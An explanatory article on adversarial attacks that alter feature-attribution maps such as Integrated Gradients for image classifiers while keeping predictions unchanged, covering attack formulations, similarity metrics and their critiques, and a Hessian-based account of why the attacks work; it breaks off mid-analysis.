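# Adversarial attacks on feature-attribution explanations and what they cost to compute

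## Feature attributions and Integrated Gradients

A feature-attribution method explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. In an image classifier the features are pixels, so the scores form a second image, usually a heatmap, that a person can lay over the original. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), shows such an overlay for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, which an eye specialist would want to check before trusting the grade.

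A map like that is much less useful if an almost identical photograph with the same grade gets a quite different map, and people can construct such photographs on purpose. Constructing them for IG takes a lot of computation, mostly because of how IG works.

### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes one score for each class. These scores, the logits, can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

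p_c = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88. The model predicts the class with the highest logit, and f(x) denotes that logit.

An attribution method can explain either the logit or the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits because lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability, but the same formulas apply to logits.

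The input gradient is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂x_i. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit changes with feature i while the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all d derivatives with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

Many image classifiers alternate linear layers with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Its slope jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive inputs.

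An attribution map is the vector of scores, one for each of the d input features, that a method gives for one prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a map has d unknowns and the prediction supplies only one number, so infinitely many maps are compatible with it. Researchers have mostly responded by listing properties that a good map should have and then looking for methods whose maps have them.

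### The simple gradient and where it fails

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given input its gradient plays the part of the weights. The simple gradient map is therefore

φ_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

and it costs one gradient computation. (For colour images they kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's colour channels.) A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the signed derivative by the feature's value, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) motivates it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if someone set the input to zero.

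Both methods break down where the function is flat. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a tiny network of two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. At the input (1, 1) both derivatives are zero, so the simple gradient and gradient times input give both features a score of zero, even though changing the inputs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1. This problem, usually called saturation, also affects methods that delete one feature at a time, because the remaining feature is enough to keep the output at 1.

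Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) showed in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that saturation occurs beyond toy networks, in the 22-layer image classifier Inception. They gradually brightened thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, from black to normal intensity. The score of the top class flattened out for every image, and for most of them it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits levelled off as well, so softmax's ceiling on probabilities does not explain the effect.

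They also show how saturation affects an attribution map. For a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the probability of "reflex camera" rose from 0.994 to 0.997. The gradient correctly measures how sensitive the score is at that exact input, but once the function has saturated, that sensitivity is a poor guide to what produced the score.

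### Integrated Gradients

IG gets around saturation by collecting gradients over the whole climb. The user first picks a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. IG then follows the straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

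The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In a saturated network, the attribution comes from the early part of the path, where the function is still rising.

The main attraction of IG is completeness, the property that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(b). The proof uses g(t), the value of f at the point t along the path. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over all features of (x_i − b_i) times the derivative of f with respect to feature i at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(b) on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. This also holds for ReLU networks, since they are differentiable almost everywhere. Completeness implies that if the input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a nonzero score.

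Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Each feature gets ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but the second gets all the credit with the baseline (1, 0), because only its value differs from the baseline. Any feature that equals its baseline value gets zero. The documentation for Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* implementation warns that a black baseline would therefore mislead in a classifier that separates night from day, because black pixels would get zero attribution even though they probably matter a great deal.

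For a deep network nobody solves the integral exactly. Software replaces it with a sum over m path points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∂f(b + (k/m)(x − b))/∂x_i

With one path point and a baseline of zero, this is just gradient times input.

### A worked example

Take the two-input network above, with the input x = (1.5, 0.5) and the baseline b = (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the attributions should add up to 1. The inputs sum to 2, well into the flat region, and the simple gradient is (0, 0). For IG with m = 5, the path points are these:

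| t | Point on the path | Output f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | (1, 1) |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 | (1, 1) |
| 0.6 | (0.9, 0.3) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 0.8 | (1.2, 0.4) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 1.0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) |

The average gradient is 2/5 = 0.4 for each feature. Multiplying it by the distance each feature moved gives IG ≈ (1.5 × 0.4, 0.5 × 0.4) = (0.6, 0.2). These add up to 0.8, which falls short of 1.

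The shortfall comes from approximating IG with a sum, not from IG itself. The function stops rising exactly halfway along the path, so the true average gradient is 0.5 and the true attributions are (0.75, 0.25), which add up to 1. With 25 path points, 12 fall on the rising half, and the estimate improves to (0.72, 0.24), which adds up to 0.96. Placement also matters, since four points, one at the middle of each quarter of the path, would give the exact answer here.

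Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this same check in practice, raising m if the sum of the attributions is too far from f(x) − f(b). They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5%. The two features in the example always have the same gradient, so their scores keep the ratio 3 to 1 whatever m is. But in a deep network the gradients of different features change at different places along the path, so too few points can distort the ranking as well as the total.

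One IG map therefore requires m gradient computations, compared with one for the simple gradient. Processing the path points in batches saves time on parallel hardware but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a baseline but takes less computation than IG. It compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences back to the features in a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function. IG produces the same map for both because it depends only on the function's gradients.

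### Ordinary adversarial examples

An ordinary adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and deliberately, so that the model's prediction changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made them in one step: compute the gradient of the model's loss (its error on the correct label) with respect to the input, and move every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail, takes many smaller steps of size α and clips the result after each one, so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value:

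x ← clip_ε( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

The bound ε is the perturbation limit, and P is the number of updates, or attack steps. Each step needs one gradient of the loss, and Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a few steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

### Measuring how far two maps agree

With predictions it is easy to tell whether an attack worked, because the label either changes or does not. Maps differ by degrees, so researchers need a measure of similarity. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, take the absolute value of every score, divide by the total so that each map sums to 1, and then compare maps by top-k intersection and rank correlation. Suppose a model has five features and two maps of this kind:

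| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Rank in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank in B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored features in one map that are also among the top k in the other. Suppose the top two features are 1 and 2 in map A, and 1 and 5 in map B. The maps share one of the two, so the intersection for k = 2 is 50%. If they still share only that feature at k = 3, the intersection drops to a third.

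Rank correlation measures how similarly the two maps rank the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Spearman's version uses the difference between each feature's two ranks. The differences here are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 20 / (5 × 24) = 0. Kendall's version counts pairs of features. Four of the ten pairs are in the same order in both maps and six are in opposite orders, which gives (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

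Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. It is 0.53 here because feature 1 is large in both maps, which outweighs the reshuffling of the other features.

So the same pair of maps looks moderately similar, half similar or unrelated, depending on the measure. The gap between measures can be large for images. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a flower whose IG map, after a small adversarial change to the image, shares only 0.1% of its top 1,000 pixels with the original map, while Kendall's correlation between the two maps is still 0.26. Rank correlation gives the thousands of unimportant pixels as much weight as the important ones, and top-k intersection ignores everything outside the top k. If a map is meant to direct someone's attention, top-k intersection is probably the more relevant measure.

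Similarity scores for attacked maps are easier to interpret with a baseline that involves no attack. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 pixel image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels by chance. Different attribution methods also often disagree about an unaltered input. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

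Papers use Spearman correlation differently, which makes their averages hard to compare. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), a study of text classifiers, replaces negative values with zero, so a reversed ranking counts the same as an unrelated one. Zeros shared by two maps can also inflate the correlation. *A Note about* (2018) compares random positive maps of 784 pixels, the size of a small handwritten-digit image, and finds a Spearman correlation above 0.8 when half of the pixels are zero in both. IG with a black baseline produces such zeros at every black pixel, so two IG maps of a digit on a black background can score high even if they differ completely on the digit itself. The paper proposes computing the correlation only over pixels that differ from the baseline.

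## Changing the explanation while keeping the prediction

Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, an explanation attack leaves the prediction alone and changes the attribution map. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, put this into symbols. Let f be the model, h(x) the attribution map for the input x, and x′ a slightly altered copy of x. A successful attack gives

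h(x′) ≠ h(x) and f(x′) ≈ f(x)

Their survey credits Ghorbani and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, in a paper that appeared online in 2017 and at a conference in 2019. The paper was motivated partly by a medical concern. If a doctor uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, an attacker who shifts the highlighted area can change where the biopsy is taken, and a colleague who checks only the diagnosis won't notice.

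The symbols ≠ and ≈ don't specify how different two maps must be before the explanation counts as changed, or how close two predictions must be before they count as the same. The two founding papers use different criteria, and researchers still disagree about both questions.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ghorbani and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for the best perturbation δ:

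maximise D(h(x), h(x + δ))

subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x

D measures how much the map has changed. The attacker can't usefully optimise the share of the top k pixels that drop out of the top k, though it is an obvious measure, because it is based on a count. A tiny change to one pixel nearly always leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to move in.

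They solve this by maximising a smooth quantity instead and counting the top pixels only afterwards. They define three such quantities, all using maps scaled to sum to 1 so that the attack can't succeed just by shrinking all the scores together.

The top-k attack lowers the total score of the pixels that were most important originally. If B is the set of the k highest-scored pixels in the original map, then

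D = −Σ_{i∈B} h_i(x′)

The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by score, as far as possible from where it started:

D = ‖C(x′) − C(x)‖, where C(x) = Σ_{i,j} h_ij(x) · (i, j)

The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region R that the attacker has picked:

D = Σ_{i∈R} h_i(x′)

The two five-feature maps from the previous section show how these behave. Map A had the scores 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and map B had 0.40, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. Suppose the features sit in a row at positions 1 to 5 and an attack has turned A into B:

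| Objective | Value for map A | Value for map B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with k = 2 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| Mass-centre | 0 | 0.9 |
| Targeted at feature 5 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

All three values go up, and as before the top-2 intersection is 50%. But the smooth top-k objective can rise without changing the intersection. If the attack had left features 1 and 2 with 0.25 each and split the rest evenly among the other three, the objective would have risen to −0.50 while the intersection stayed at 100%.

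### The algorithm, line by line

The attacker supplies the image x, the perturbation limit ε, the number of attack steps P and a step size α. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map of the original image. For the top-k attack, this fixes the set B. For the mass-centre attack, it fixes the starting point C(x).
2. Set x⁰ = x.
3. For each p from 1 to P, compute the gradient of D with respect to the current image and move every pixel by α in the direction that increases D: xᵖ = xᵖ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇D).
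4. After each move, clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.
5. At the end, go through x¹, …, xᴾ, throw out every image with a different predicted class, and return the one with the largest D among the rest.

Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent with D in place of the classification loss. This makes each step much harder to compute. D depends on the map, which consists of gradients, so the gradient of D involves second derivatives of the network. These are zero in a ReLU network, so the attackers replace ReLU with a smooth activation function while they compute the updates. The finished images also work on the original network.

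If the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel moves by the same amount at each step, however weakly it affects the map. An attacker allowed to change every pixel by up to ε might as well change them all.

The algorithm uses the label only in the last step of the search. Images produced along the way can fall into another class, and the algorithm ignores those that do. It keeps all the images instead of returning only the final one because the final image may have the wrong label and, with a fixed step size, may also have overshot a better one.

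### What the first attack did to real maps

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the simple gradient, IG and DeepLIFT. Their main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a compact pretrained image classifier. They repeated it on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images in ten classes, with their own network, which classified 73% of test images correctly. They used an average image instead of a black one as the baseline for both IG and DeepLIFT. The largest perturbation they allowed was around ε = 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see.

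The comparison was random noise, which raised or lowered each pixel by ε at random. At ε = 8, the maps before and after adding noise shared, on average, less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels for all three methods. A drop in top-k intersection to 30% therefore doesn't show that an attack works better than random noise.

The attacks changed the attributions far more than random noise did. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) reports exact averages for IG from a rerun of the experiment on SqueezeNet. The original and altered maps shared 5% of their top 1,000 pixels after the top-k attack, 9% after the mass-centre attack and 31% after random noise. Chance would give about 2%, so by this measure an attacked IG map has very little in common with the original.

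In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, the top-k and mass-centre attacks were about equally strong as measured by top-k intersection and rank correlation, but the mass-centre attack changed the explanations more visibly. The predicted label never changed, and the network's confidence in it didn't change much, even though the algorithm doesn't constrain that confidence.

IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, though only in relative terms, given the 5% above. It held up best on top-k intersection, rank correlation and the distance the centre of mass moved, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 maps were more robust overall than the ImageNet maps, which the researchers attributed to the smaller number of pixels. The attack also worked in a smaller test on Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network instead of using gradients directly.

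The results for the targeted attack are individual examples, because each image needs its own target region and an average would mean little. In one example, the network correctly recognises a trailer truck. After a perturbation with ε = 8, the prediction is unchanged, but the maps from all three methods highlight a cloud above the truck. A person who saw those maps would probably conclude that the network had learned something absurd.

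### Choosing the whole map

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went beyond moving the scores onto a cloud and chose the entire explanation. Their opening example is a photograph whose manipulated map shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

They set three conditions for the manipulated image x_adv. The network's output should stay approximately constant, the map should be close to a target map h_target, and the perturbation should be too small to see. The first two go into a loss function, which the attacker minimises by gradient descent on the image:

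L = ‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

Here g(x) is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term is the squared distance between the current map and the target, summed over all pixels. The second term penalises any change in the outputs, and γ sets its weight relative to the first. If γ is too small, the prediction changes, and if it is too large, the map hardly changes.

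The loss has no term for the third condition, that the perturbation be small. The algorithm also sets no limit ε on the perturbation's size, and after each step it only makes sure that the pixels still form a valid image. The perturbations stay small because the search starts at the original image and takes small steps, and the researchers checked afterwards that they had stayed small. This is a weaker constraint than a hard limit, and it makes the results difficult to compare with attacks at a fixed ε.

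The target can be any map. In the main experiment, the researchers drew two ImageNet photographs at random, computed the map of one, and altered the other until its map matched. A picture of a dog, for example, ended up with the explanation of a picture of a cat. They did this for 100 images per attribution method on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. The six methods were the simple gradient, gradient times input, IG, and three that modify the backward pass through the network: guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution.

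The attack succeeded on all six explanation methods. Every manipulated image kept its classification, and the change in the output vector typically had a length of about 0.001. The Pearson correlation between the original and manipulated images was typically above 0.99. The correlation between the manipulated maps and their targets was lower, mostly between 0.7 and 1, but the maps in the published examples are easy to mistake for the targets.

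Dombrowski and colleagues obtained comparable results with the simple gradient on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, though the match was looser, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. They also manipulated layer-wise relevance propagation explanations on CIFAR-10. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one network or one family of attribution methods, but they tested integrated gradients only on VGG-16.

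### Same label or same output

The two attacks define an unchanged prediction differently. The first requires only that the label stay the same, so with two classes, a network's confidence could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without violating the constraint. The new map may not be wrong in that case, because a network that has become unsure about an image may well have different reasons for its answer.

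Holding all the outputs nearly constant closes this loophole. It also further constrains attacks on IG, because completeness means that if the output doesn't change, neither does the total of the IG scores. The attack can only redistribute that total among the pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues could still reproduce the map of an unrelated photograph, which shows that completeness constrains a map very little.

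In practice, the two papers differ less than their definitions suggest, since Ghorbani and colleagues also saw little change in confidence, although they didn't require it.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the earlier attacks as untargeted, meaning that they change the map in an unstructured way, and their own as targeted. "Untargeted" fits the top-k and mass-centre attacks but is a bit unfair to the third, in which the attacker chooses a region where the scores should gather. The attacker specifies more in Dombrowski and colleagues' method, since a target map fixes the score of every pixel.

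Changing a map in any direction is enough to show that it is unreliable, but deceiving someone usually takes a specific change. Suppose a lender wants to hide that its model relies on an applicant's postcode. A scrambled map would only raise questions, so the lender needs a plausible map that points to income. Baniecki and Biecek cite systems that help judges decide on bail as a setting where such manipulation would be a real threat.

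Untargeted attacks are still the more common way to measure attribution robustness. They need no arbitrary choice of target, so their results are easy to average over many images. But the usefulness of those averages depends on how well change in the attribution is measured, and most of the criticism has been about that measure.

### When scores move to the pixel next door

Suppose a map's top pixels form a vertical line, one pixel wide, along the edge of a petal. If the line moves one pixel to the right, the top-k intersection drops from 100% to zero, even though nobody comparing the two maps would say that the explanation had changed.

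Kamath and colleagues argue that this happens very often and makes attributions look more fragile than they are. Their clearest evidence is that random noise changed the top 100 IG pixels slightly more than the mass-centre attack did on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. By this measure, 54% of those pixels stayed in the top 100 after random noise, compared with 56% after the attack.

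LENS is a family of measures that tolerate small shifts in the position of the top pixels between two attribution maps. It draws a square window around each top-k pixel of one map and counts the top-k pixels of the other map that fall inside any window, whereas ordinary top-k intersection counts only pixels that are in both sets. With a tolerance of w pixels, the window is 2w + 1 pixels wide, so a tolerance of zero gives ordinary top-k intersection.

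A second change deals with maps whose top pixels cluster in one spot even though the image has several important parts. The researchers pick the highest-scored pixel, rule out everything in the window around it, and repeat with the remaining pixels until they have k pixels that are spread out. They then apply LENS to these.

For IG on ImageNet, with k = 1,000 and a tolerance of three pixels, the results look like this:

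| Change to the image | Top pixels in common | New top pixels near an old one | The same, with spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Mass-centre attack | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The middle column supports the criticism for random noise, but much less for the attacks. Most of the damage from noise consists of small shifts, since the score rises from 0.31 to 0.85 once the metric tolerates them. After the top-k attack, around 70% of the top pixels still have no original top pixel within three pixels in any direction. On this evidence, top-k intersection exaggerates the effect of noise on ImageNet maps, but the attacks still do most of what their inventors claimed.

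Ghorbani and colleagues reported in an appendix that noise disturbed local pockets of the attribution map but left its overall shape largely intact. Of their three measures, the shift in the map's centre of mass best matched the change people perceive, and small local movements barely affect it.

The last column of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because two unrelated maps could score well above 0.6. The images measure 227 by 227 pixels, so 1,000 windows of 7 by 7 pixels placed at random would cover about 61% of the image. If the pixels have to keep their distance from each other, their windows overlap less and cover even more. A score of 0.73 after an attack may therefore be only slightly better than chance. The middle column has the same problem to a lesser degree, because top pixels in real maps tend to clump together and their windows overlap heavily.

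Small images also make chance matches more likely. On Fashion-MNIST, the top-k attack leaves 38% of the top 100 pixels in common, and counting pixels within one pixel of each other as matches raises this above 90%. But 100 randomly placed windows of 3 by 3 pixels would cover about two-thirds of a 28 by 28 image, so many of these matches could occur by chance. The attack probably causes mostly local changes here, but the increase overstates how much of the map the attack preserves.

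These attacks were also not optimised against LENS, and an attack that maximises one measure of change will generally look weaker on a different one. Kamath and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding a LENS measure to the attack's objective, but to their surprise the attack got worse, even as measured by LENS. They concluded that attacking such measures may require fundamentally different ideas. The maps may be robust in this sense, or this particular objective may just be hard to optimise. Until it is known which, a high LENS score is best read as an upper limit on robustness.

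### What people see

Kamath and colleagues also showed participants a photograph of a flower with two IG maps, one from the original image and one from an attacked or noisy copy, without saying which was which. Participants chose among five answers about whether the maps were similar and whether each explained the image well. In the main result, about 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k intersection. For random noise, agreement with LENS was above 90%.

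The way the researchers grouped the answers weakens this result. They counted a response as agreeing with top-k intersection only if the participant thought the original map explained the image and the altered one did not. They put everyone who preferred the altered map in the LENS group, along with everyone who answered that both maps explained the image well "but are dissimilar", even though this last answer agrees with top-k intersection, which also rates the maps as dissimilar.

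The survey does support the claim that people often can't tell which of two maps was attacked, or at least don't find the attacked one a worse explanation. On one question, more than half of the LENS group preferred the attacked map. This doesn't make the attack harmless, since an altered map that people find convincing is, if anything, more useful to an attacker than one that looks broken.

### The case for the older measures

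Rank correlation and top-k intersection are still used despite this criticism, and there are decent reasons to keep them. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, treat Kendall's correlation as the key measure because it captures the order of importance among features, which is a large part of what people want from an attribution map. They also point out that earlier work on attribution robustness used it throughout, so dropping it would make new results hard to compare with old ones.

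Their main argument is against replacing rank correlation with a plain distance between maps. They show three altered maps of the same image that have the same sum of absolute differences from the original map but very different rank correlations with it. The same thing can happen with just three features, scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Changing the scores to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 moves them by a total of 0.2 and preserves their order. Changing them to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 also moves them by 0.2, but it swaps the second and third features, and Kendall's correlation falls from 1 to 0.33.

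Like counting top pixels, Kendall's correlation has no useful gradient, so nobody can optimise it directly. Wang and Kong recommend cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two maps, as a smooth substitute. In the example it is 0.985 for the first change and 0.974 for the second, which is the right order. Wang and Kong prove that a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher expected Kendall's correlation. The proof needs fairly specific assumptions about how the two maps are related, and it concerns averages, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any single pair of maps. They are also wary of Pearson correlation, which can change sharply when the scores in a map are all nearly equal.

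Distances can also give a useless map a perfect score, since a method that gave every pixel the same score would be completely stable. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) face a mild form of this problem in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They still describe IG maps as open to drastic change from imperceptible perturbations, and they propose a variant with an adjustable temperature. Raising the temperature spreads the scores more evenly over the pixels, but they note that too much of this makes the map worse at telling features apart. Alongside stability, they report separate tests of whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction.

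Tolerating small shifts makes sense for images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Neighbouring columns in a loan application may be income and age, and an attack that moves the attribution from one to the other has changed the explanation completely. Kamath and colleagues restrict their analysis to images for the sake of focus, but the idea more or less requires that restriction. Exact top-k intersection still looks like the better choice for tables. For photographs, the most informative option is probably to report top-k intersection with a LENS score, the result for random noise and the level that unrelated maps would reach.

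### Which inputs count as similar

All of these measures compare the maps of two inputs that are assumed to be nearly the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Rethinking Robustness*. Even if two images look the same to a person, or differ little in every pixel, the network may respond to them differently. If it does, a good attribution method should produce different maps, and a test that penalises it for doing so is measuring a weakness of the network rather than the method.

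Ghorbani and colleagues had made much the same point about their own results. The simple gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The two maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two images, so in their view the attack doesn't show that the attribution method is broken.

Kiourti and colleagues build this into the definition of similarity. An input x̃ counts as similar to x if it is close in pixel values and also gets nearly the same logit for the predicted class y:

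‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |f_y(x̃) − f_y(x)| ≤ δ

The method trains a separate generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image x. The GAN learns to produce near-copies of x that keep its label while their logit moves away from the original by up to δ. Here δ is a limit on the change in the logit, not a perturbation as before. The robustness score is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of these near-copies, so lower is better.

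They then tested about eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one good network and one bad one, stopping the bad one's training after one or two passes through the data. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 84% and 57%. An older robustness measure, which compares the map of an input with the maps of nearby training examples, ranked the methods differently depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, IG ranked last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. The new score gave the same ranking for both networks, which they take as evidence that it measures the method rather than the network.

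The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because a consistent ranking could also come from something unrelated to robustness. For instance, the score uses plain distances, so a method that tends to produce small numbers will look robust on any network unless all the maps are first put on a common scale.

The new definition is also less strict in practice than in theory. The paper's examples use δ = 5, a value the researchers deliberately set high to cover as many similar images as possible. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the predicted class has a probability of 0.993. If its logit drops by 5, the probability falls to 0.5. A limit that loose comes close to requiring only the same label. Six years earlier, Dombrowski and colleagues had kept the outputs much closer to constant and could still replace the map with almost anything. So the objection has some force against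 attacks that preserve only the label, but not against map manipulation in general.

Averaging over GAN-generated images estimates how much an attribution map will vary among typical near-copies of an image, which is useful if nobody is trying to interfere. The average is a poor guide to the worst case, because a GAN that samples typical near-copies can easily miss the rare one with a completely different map. An attacker uses hundreds of steps to search for that rare image.

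## Why small input changes can move attributions

An explanation attack works when the network's gradient changes quickly in some direction while its output barely changes. Second derivatives measure how quickly the gradient changes, so simple calculations with them explain much of why attacks succeed.

### What the Hessian predicts

The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of f at the input x. Its entry H_ij is the rate at which the derivative for feature i changes as feature j changes. For a small perturbation δ,

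∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

so the simple gradient map is stable if Hδ is small for every perturbation the attacker may use.

A small perturbation needs curvature to change attributions disproportionately, so this attack fails on a linear model. If f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w at every input and the Hessian H is zero. IG gives feature i the score w_i(x_i − b_i), which a perturbation δ changes by only w_i δ_i. If a pixel moves 1% further from its baseline value, its score grows by 1%.

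A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. H is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the formula predicts no change even though a perturbation can cross many boundaries at once. The formula is still useful for the smooth approximation that attackers substitute for the ReLU network while they search.

### Why a single layer is not enough

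The simplest model that Ghorbani and colleagues consider open to attack is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function g, so f(x) = g(w · x). Its derivatives are

∇f = g′(w · x) w and Hδ = g″(w · x) (w · δ) w

Dividing entry i of Hδ by entry i of the gradient gives the relative change in the score of feature i:

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε maximizes w · δ by choosing δ = ε · sign(w). This gives w · δ = ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

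The sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, grows with the number of features, d, even if the ordinary length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) stays fixed. If that length is 1 and all the weights are equal in size, each has size 1/√d and ‖w‖₁ = √d. That is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, so the same ε has about seven times the effect on the photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why their CIFAR-10 maps were more robust, but their two experiments also used different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

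A bigger limitation of the result is that the relative change is the same for every feature. If one score doubles, they all double, so the map is unchanged once it is scaled to sum to 1. The calculation shows that the size of the gradient becomes more sensitive in high dimensions, but it doesn't explain how an attack reorders the pixels.

In a one-layer model, the attacker also can't change the gradient without changing the output. The perturbation ε · sign(w) changes w · x the most, so it is also the best attack on the prediction. If the attacker requires w · δ = 0 to keep the output fixed, the gradient doesn't change either.

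### How a second layer separates the map from the prediction

With a layer of hidden units, each with its own weight vector w_j and output weight v_j, the model becomes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j g(w_j · x)

and its derivatives are

∇f = Σ_j v_j g′(w_j · x) w_j and Hδ = Σ_j v_j g″(w_j · x) (w_j · δ) w_j

The gradient is a mixture of several weight vectors. A perturbation can increase one unit's slope and reduce another's, which changes the proportions of the mixture and therefore the ranking of the features.

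Ghorbani and colleagues analyze the case in which the weight vectors are all at right angles. For a perturbation of a given length, the gradient changes most when the perturbation points along one weight vector, the one with the largest |v_j g″(w_j · x)| · ‖w_j‖². The output changes fastest along the gradient, which combines all the weight vectors. If h units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is 1/√h. The angle is 45° for two units and about 84° for a hundred.

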